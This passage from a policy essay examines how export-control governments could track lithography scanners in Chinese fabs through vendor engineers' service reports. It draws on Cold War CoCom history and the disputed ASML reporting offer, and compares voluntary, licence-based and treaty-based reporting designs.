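Like scanners, powerful computers have both civilian and military uses. The same Cold War machine could forecast the weather or help design a weapon. The United States and its allies restricted exports through a committee called CoCom but allowed some sales. Mario Daniels has written a history of American high-performance computer exports to the Soviet Union (reprinted by DAAD, the German academic exchange service, 2024). The US government attached special safeguards to these exports.

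A presidential decision in the CIA's public archive shows that officials were still working out what such safeguards should involve. It ordered studies of which measures were effective and economically feasible, called for ways to control technical information, software and training, and put China under the same computer restrictions as the Soviet Union. Officials thus worried about what a supplier might teach its customer as well as about the machine. The MATCH Act reflects the same worry about lithography service. On this view, an engineer in a foreign fab is a way for technology to leak, and any information the engineer brings back has to be worth that risk.

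Governments could also refuse a sale, so that nobody had to check later what the Soviet owners were doing with the computer. Time reported that President Carter's administration denied a licence for a Cyber 76, a large American computer bound for Moscow, after Defense Department scientists became alarmed. The US military and intelligence agencies were using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to decipher codes and interpret satellite data. Most of the immersion scanners that matter today are already in China, so it is too late to refuse their sale.

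After the Cold War, Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, argued for a more cooperative approach in *High-Performance Computing*. They noted that CoCom had relied very little on Soviet cooperation because it assumed the Soviet Union would try to divert technology. They hoped that Russians would now work with Western governments, vendors and users to keep computers away from military projects, and that the controls could then be relaxed. They also argued that total control over a computer centre would give its owners no opportunity to show good faith. The same argument favours asking Chinese fabs to consent to location reports before trying to collect them secretly. A fab's consent would be some evidence of good faith, though a dishonest fab might also consent and then hide a different scanner.

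Goodman and colleagues also explain why computers were becoming hard to control. Companies had made common microprocessors by the hundred thousand. Dozens could fit in a suitcase, and owners replaced broken ones instead of having them repaired. Immersion scanners are easier to track because they are few, large and regularly need repair.

### When the supplier breaks the rules

Relying on a vendor for information assumes that the vendor is following the rules. In the main technology scandal of the Cold War, the Soviet KGB obtained restricted computer controls for machine tools in the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The controls came from two Japanese companies, Toshiba Machine and Itochu, and from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company.

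A monitor could not have expected Toshiba Machine to report its own illegal sale. Nor could it expect a report from a scanner vendor that had knowingly broken the law, and that vendor's service records would be least reliable for the machines it sold illegally. Records from outside the company, such as customs declarations and freight documents, would be better sources. There is no public evidence that ASML has made such a sale. As far as anyone has shown, the machines SMIC used for Huawei's chips reached China legally, and in such cases the vendor has less to hide.

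The US government also reacted unusually strongly to the Toshiba case. ChinaTalk argues that governments overlooked most evasions of the CoCom rules, including semiconductor smuggling between 1977 and 1980 and the diversion of VAX computers in 1983, even though both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. An engineer deciding whether to risk reporting a missing scanner would have reason to wonder whether any government would act.

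## Setting up a reporting arrangement

A government that wants reports from vendors' engineers must first decide whether it wants those engineers in Chinese fabs, because they keep the scanners productive. If they leave, the scanners slowly deteriorate, but no outsiders regularly see the machines anymore.

### Withdrawing engineers or keeping them in place

The first argument for withdrawing service is that an export ban leaves the scanners already in China running. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that has endorsed the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, expects Beijing to use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML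 out of the market, which would mean ASML is helping its customers replace it.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who now runs a research and advisory firm, wants a legal ban rather than a request to the companies. "I support making it illegal to do this," he told The Economist.

A government that allows servicing in order to get engineers' reports also helps scanners keep printing chips. On the rough figures used earlier for SMIC, an immersion scanner running at full capacity could print almost 250,000 working AI dies a year. If an engineer sees the scanner twice a year, the government allows up to 125,000 dies per report, which is a lot in return for a serial number and a date. The real number of AI dies per report is much lower, since many Chinese scanners make other chips and a scanner would keep working for some time after the engineers left.

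Those who want the engineers to stay mostly give reasons other than monitoring. In written answers to parliament in June, the Dutch trade minister opposed the MATCH Act for reasons of sovereignty and trade (Sjoerdsma, 2026). According to The Economist, the Dutch also see a contradiction in American policy, because Washington wants to restrict older DUV machines while allowing Nvidia to sell China its H200 AI chips, which only some of the latest EUV machines can make. Withdrawing engineers from China's fabs achieves less if China can buy good AI chips.

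The monitoring argument for keeping ASML's engineers in a fab is that withdrawing them would be hard to reverse. A fab that had learned to manage without ASML would have little reason to let the engineers back in. Its owner could also move scanners more freely, because if ASML serviced none of them, it couldn't notice when one dropped out of contact. And the fab might keep producing, as YMTC did after American engineers left.

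If the government wants to reduce China's output of AI chips and sees no prospect of an agreement, withdrawing the engineers is the better choice, although output may fall slowly. If it wants an agreement that lets fabs keep operating within limits, it needs people who can see the machines. Letting engineers stay without asking them to report is the hardest policy to defend, because the scanners keep working and no government learns where they are. As far as is publicly known, that was the situation in Chinese fabs in early December 2026.

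Governments also have options between these two. They could license repairs but refuse upgrades that improve overlay, so that engineers kept visiting without making the scanners more capable. If they decided to withdraw the engineers, they could first have them record the serial number and building of every scanner on a final visit. That list would soon be out of date, but inspectors arriving years later would at least know which machines to look for.

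### The alleged offer to Washington

The Dutch book *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"; Baazil and Koc, 2025) claims that ASML itself once offered to stay and report. ASML denies making any such offer. The book describes the struggle over ASML's exports, which Baazil and Koc had both covered for Bloomberg.

The alleged offer followed a quarrel over sales in 2023. *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, Morales's article for Tom's Hardware, summarises the story from the book and from a report in NL Times, an English-language Dutch news site. In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to restrict DUV exports to China from September, with full effect by January 2024. Until then, under a "gentleman's agreement", ASML was to ship only a limited number of machines already under contract. According to the book, Peter Wennink,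 then ASML's chief executive, sold more than that. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, reportedly told him that ASML was entering dangerous territory and had to regain Washington's trust.

The United States also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines in China. According to a fuller text of Morales's article on the website 3DTested, Wennink allegedly responded that ASML would go on servicing its Chinese customers' machines and that its engineers would report on developments inside those companies. The book quotes a senior US official as saying that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China", though the article's headline attributes that idea to ASML.

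The US government evidently did not accept such reports as a substitute for a ban. According to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), the Biden administration was still urging the Dutch to stop the servicing in April 2024. American officials may have doubted the reports, or valued them less than the damage a ban would do to Chinese production.

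Baazil and Koc spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, on condition of anonymity. They say that important revelations always rest on several sources, and never on people from only one side of the negotiations or without direct knowledge of events. ASML did not cooperate with the book, but Baazil and Koc found sources inside the company independently. These rules are sensible for reporting on secret talks, but readers cannot tell who described the offer or whether anyone wrote it down.

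ASML rejected the claim on 20 November 2025 in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), calling any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". It had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate, and it reserved the right to take further action. ASML did not say what, if anything, it had discussed with American officials about servicing. The two accounts may partly describe the same conversation, though this is only a guess. A proposal to share some service data in return for permission to keep working might look like spying to an official and like ordinary compliance to the company.

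Van der Lugt, the China specialist who had objected to Nieuwsuur's story about military customers, called the claim about the broken gentleman's agreement "thinly sourced". She also wrote that Koc had admitted to her and another China expert, in a private conversation, that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information for certain ASML stories. She did not name the stories, so they may not concern the alleged offer. Leaks from officials can be accurate, but American officials who wanted a servicing ban had a reason to make ASML look untrustworthy, so a claim that rests partly on them should be treated with caution.

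The claim that ASML made the offer remains disputed. Even if it is false, Chinese officials have now read that ASML's engineers might be informers, and an engineer in Shanghai could suffer for that. The episode is also a reason not to keep reporting secret. Too many people in too many governments would know about it, and local staff would be in the most danger if it came out.

### Three ways to organise reporting

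The three designs compared here are hypothetical, and in all of them the customers know that the vendor is reporting. The designs differ mainly in who can require the vendor to report and who can enter the fab to check.

| | Voluntary statement | Licence condition | Treaty duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor reports | Totals by model and country, and how many scanners its engineers have seen recently | Serial number, building and date for each visit, and a list of scanners with no recent visit | The same, plus any move or resale the vendor knows about |
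| To whom | Whomever the vendor chooses | The government that issues the licence | A treaty body, with a copy for the host state |
| How often | When the vendor wishes, perhaps every quarter | After each visit, with a full list every quarter | Within a few days of each visit, with a full list every quarter |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless the vendor hires an auditor | Licensing officials and customs, mainly from documents | Inspectors inside the fab |
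| How it is most likely to fail | The vendor leaves out awkward facts | The fab stops using licensed service, or the government stops granting licences | The host state hides scanners or puts pressure on engineers |

### Voluntary statements by the vendor

ASML's 2026 document about its EUV machines was a statement of this kind. In a regular version for China, ASML might state that it had delivered 300 immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs and that its engineers had seen 240 of them in the past three months. ASML could compile this from its existing service records, without waiting for a new law or naming any customer.

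Such a statement would be somewhat useful even without an inspector. ASML's shares trade in Amsterdam and on NASDAQ, so a knowingly false figure could lead to claims from investors as well as trouble with governments. An auditor could compare the 240 sightings with a sample of work orders. If the number fell from 240 to 150 within a year, governments would know that they were losing track of machines.

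But totals reveal little about where a particular scanner is. If an owner moves a machine from a declared fab in Shanghai to a secret one in Shenzhen, China's total is still 300 scanners. To reveal the move, ASML would have to report each scanner's serial number and building, which would give outsiders information about individual customers.

In October 2025 the television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML whether it recognised five Chinese customers, how it investigated customers in China, and whether it mattered what they produced. ASML replied that it never shares information about other companies or customers, and that a supplier cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls because national security is a matter for governments. It did not describe how it investigates its customers. A government might get fuller answers than a television programme, especially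 from a company that needed a licence. But under a voluntary system, ASML could give a government the same reply.

A request from a foreign parliament does not change this. In November 2024 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the US Congress was demanding information about ASML's exports to China, and members of the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked their government about it. The government replied that the US House China committee had sent written questions to ASML and four other large companies, and that ASML would decide for itself how to answer.

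Voluntary statements would work best as a trial. ASML and one customer could agree on a form, use it for a year and find out how often honest records contain mistakes. A foreign-owned fab in China would be the easiest place to start, because its owner would probably have less to fear from a foreign government reading the reports. But a fab with something to hide might not join.

### Reporting as a condition of a servicing licence

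The Dutch government judges each export licence application on the goods, their stated use and their end user. It could approve a year's supply of controlled parts and software for one fab on condition that ASML reported every visit there. ASML would include the condition in its service contract, and the fab would have to accept it or do without the parts and software.

The government could then check ASML's reports when the licence came up for renewal. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) describes servicing licences with a fixed expiry date, which would suit a regular check. Suppose a fab has twenty scanners on its licence and ASML has confirmed eighteen. Officials could ask ASML to find the other two before they renew, and the fab, wanting the licence renewed, would have a reason to let an engineer look.

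The checkers would mostly work in an office in the Netherlands. They could compare visits with customs records, parts shipments and earlier lists. If they suspected a false report, customs could investigate and pass any criminal offences to prosecutors, according to Bloomberg. None of these officials could enter a fab in China. There may also be too few of them, since van der Lugt argues that the Dutch government lacks the staff and expertise to vet every part of a lithography machine. Checking a list of serial numbers should be much easier than judging what each spare part could do, but it would still be new work.

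The condition would also leave gaps in reporting. A visit that needed no controlled parts or software might produce no report. A fab could also use stockpiled spare parts or have its own technicians do the work. Officials would therefore learn more about customers who depended heavily on ASML than about those preparing to do without it.

If ASML reports a missing scanner and the government responds by refusing the fab all further licences, the engineers leave and the reports stop. The government could instead refuse upgrades but still allow basic repairs, provided that the fab lets engineers check its remaining machines. This penalty would be milder, but it would keep engineers in the fab.

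Sjoerdsma read the US MATCH Act in June as creating a presumption that officials would refuse servicing licences. A government cannot attach reporting conditions to licences it refuses. The softer version reported in December would let US officials attach such conditions if they chose to.

Who receives the reports would matter almost as much as what is in them. Reports to Washington would probably cause ASML more legal trouble in China than reports to The Hague. They would also cause friction in Europe, although Sjoerdsma would not speculate about using European legal protections against the American law. But Dutch officials might keep the reports to themselves, which would do little to reassure American officials who distrust ASML. The Dutch government (2024) refused to say how many ASML machines were operating in Russia because a company's past exports are confidential.

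The two governments could agree to share a short summary, such as the number of scanners confirmed at each fab. They might negotiate this through Pax Silica, an alliance of countries in the Western AI supply chain that the Netherlands joined in June 2026. The Economist suggests the alliance could help its members unify export controls on EUV technology, but nobody has publicly proposed using it to share service reports.

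China might respond by punishing the Netherlands as well as ASML. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to stop it from moving operations to China. Beijing then blocked Nexperia's exports from China, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. A reporting condition is a much smaller step than taking over a company. The Dutch could also say that their export policy applies to all countries alike, but Beijing would not see a condition as neutral if in practice it affected mainly Chinese fabs.

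### A treaty duty with inspectors to follow up

Under a treaty, the host state would agree to the reports in advance and pass a law requiring vendors and fabs to cooperate, so an engineer in Shenzhen who recorded a serial number would be obeying Chinese law.

The procedure could follow the one that Scher and Thiergart propose for AI chips, in which verifiers first locate the chips through owners' reports and physical inspections, and then monitor them. For scanners, each country would declare every machine, with its serial number and building, and inspectors would visit once to check the declaration. After that, vendors would report each service visit, and inspectors would return only when a scanner had gone too long without a reported service visit or the records were inconsistent. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections need no new technology and could begin immediately if countries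 allowed access.

The declaration would have to include scanners that foreign vendors do not service, such as those made in China. Chinese makers could report in the same way, but inspectors would need to visit these machines more often, because a foreign government would have little reason to trust a Chinese company's reports on Chinese fabs. China could say the same about American companies. A treaty that also covered fabs outside China would be more acceptable to Beijing.

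Both governments would have to change their laws. China would need to exempt treaty reports from its rules on secrets and data. The United States would need to license the servicing that the treaty relied on, because ASML cannot report from a fab that American law forbids it to enter. The treaty would also need a provision for what happens if ASML decides a contract is no longer profitable. The treaty body could pay for a basic visit to each scanner twice a year, which would also make the engineer less dependent on the customer.

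A determined host state could still cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from governments with plenty of money and skill. Such a government could leave some scanners undeclared, pressure engineers, or delay inspectors while a fab changed its masks. Vendors' delivery records would help inspectors find undeclared imported machines. To find machines the country built in secret, inspectors would need other leads, such as purchases of lenses, lasers and wafers. The treaty body could not stop the host state from expelling everyone, though the other members would know from an expulsion that something was wrong.

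A monitor would prefer a treaty, but a treaty could take many years. A licence condition needs only the cooperation of the vendor's own government, the vendor and customers that want its parts. If the Dutch government used the same short form for licence reports that a treaty body might later use, the early records would give inspectors a history of each scanner. However, a condition imposed by one side could make China less willing to negotiate a shared system.

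### A fleet of 300 scanners

The number of follow-up checks depends heavily on how often engineers visit. Suppose a country has 300 immersion scanners, about as many DUV machines as IO+ says are running in Chinese fabs, and all of them are working where their owners say they are. If service calls come at random, some scanners will still go three months without one:

| Service | Working scanners with no report in three months | Follow-up |
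|---|---|---|
| Two calls a month each | Fewer than one | Visit any silent scanner |
| One call a month each | About 15 | Check the vendor's files, ask the owner, then visit those still unexplained |
| One call a month each, but the vendor reports only half | About 67 | Audit the vendor's work orders before bothering the owners |
| One call every six months each | About 180 | Wait for the planned maintenance date and ask about missed visits |
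| One call a month for 150 scanners, none for the rest | 7 or 8, plus all 150 without service | Inspect the fabs that get no service |

With one call a month, the monitor would have about 60 gaps in reporting to investigate each year. Most would have ordinary explanations, such as a late form or an idle machine. ASML's staff could settle some of them in a day by searching the work orders, and only the rest would need a visit.

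Suppose that owners have secretly moved three of the 300 scanners, and that those three produce no calls. With one call a month, the monitor sees about 18 silent machines, of which only one in six has moved. With two calls a month, the monitor sees about four, of which three have moved, so an inspector sent to a silent scanner is much more likely to find an empty space. More frequent service reduces the number of inspections needed and makes each one easier to justify to the owner.

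Fifteen silent scanners are too many for the monitor to ignore, because by the earlier estimate six or seven machines working without a break could supply all the dies that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. Scher and Thiergart suggest a test for data centres, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what its chips have done, the verifier checks the record, and the operator then shows that the remaining unverified time is too short for a violation. A monitor could apply the same test to scanners by following up on silent machines until too few were left unexplained to matter. It would need to explain at least ten of the 15, and preferably all of them.

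The unserviced half of the fleet would fail this test completely. It contains more than twenty times as many scanners as Huawei's target would theoretically require, and waiting longer would not help, because engineers will never be called out to service it. The monitor could send inspectors under a treaty, but under a voluntary system or a licence condition it could only ask the owners where the machines were.

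Those inspections would need few people, and finding the staff would be much easier than getting permission to enter the fabs. If each fab has ten scanners, the 150 scanners are in 15 fabs, and four visits a year to each fab make 60 visits. Three inspectors spending two days on each visit would use 360 inspector-days a year, fewer than the 600 that the IAEA may spend at a single plant with 400 kg of plutonium. Checking a random sample would save little. If seven scanners were missing, inspectors would have to check 52 of the 150 to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. Those 52 would be spread across nearly every fab, so inspectors might as well check every scanner.

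The MATCH Act would restrict servicing at advanced fabs first, so the 150 scanners without reports would probably include most of those that make AI chips. The almost half of the fleet that engineers could still confirm might be mainly machines that print chips for cars and household appliances. An owner could also move a scanner from a serviced fab to an unserviced one. The monitor would notice that reports on the scanner had stopped, but could find it only by inspecting the unserviced fab.
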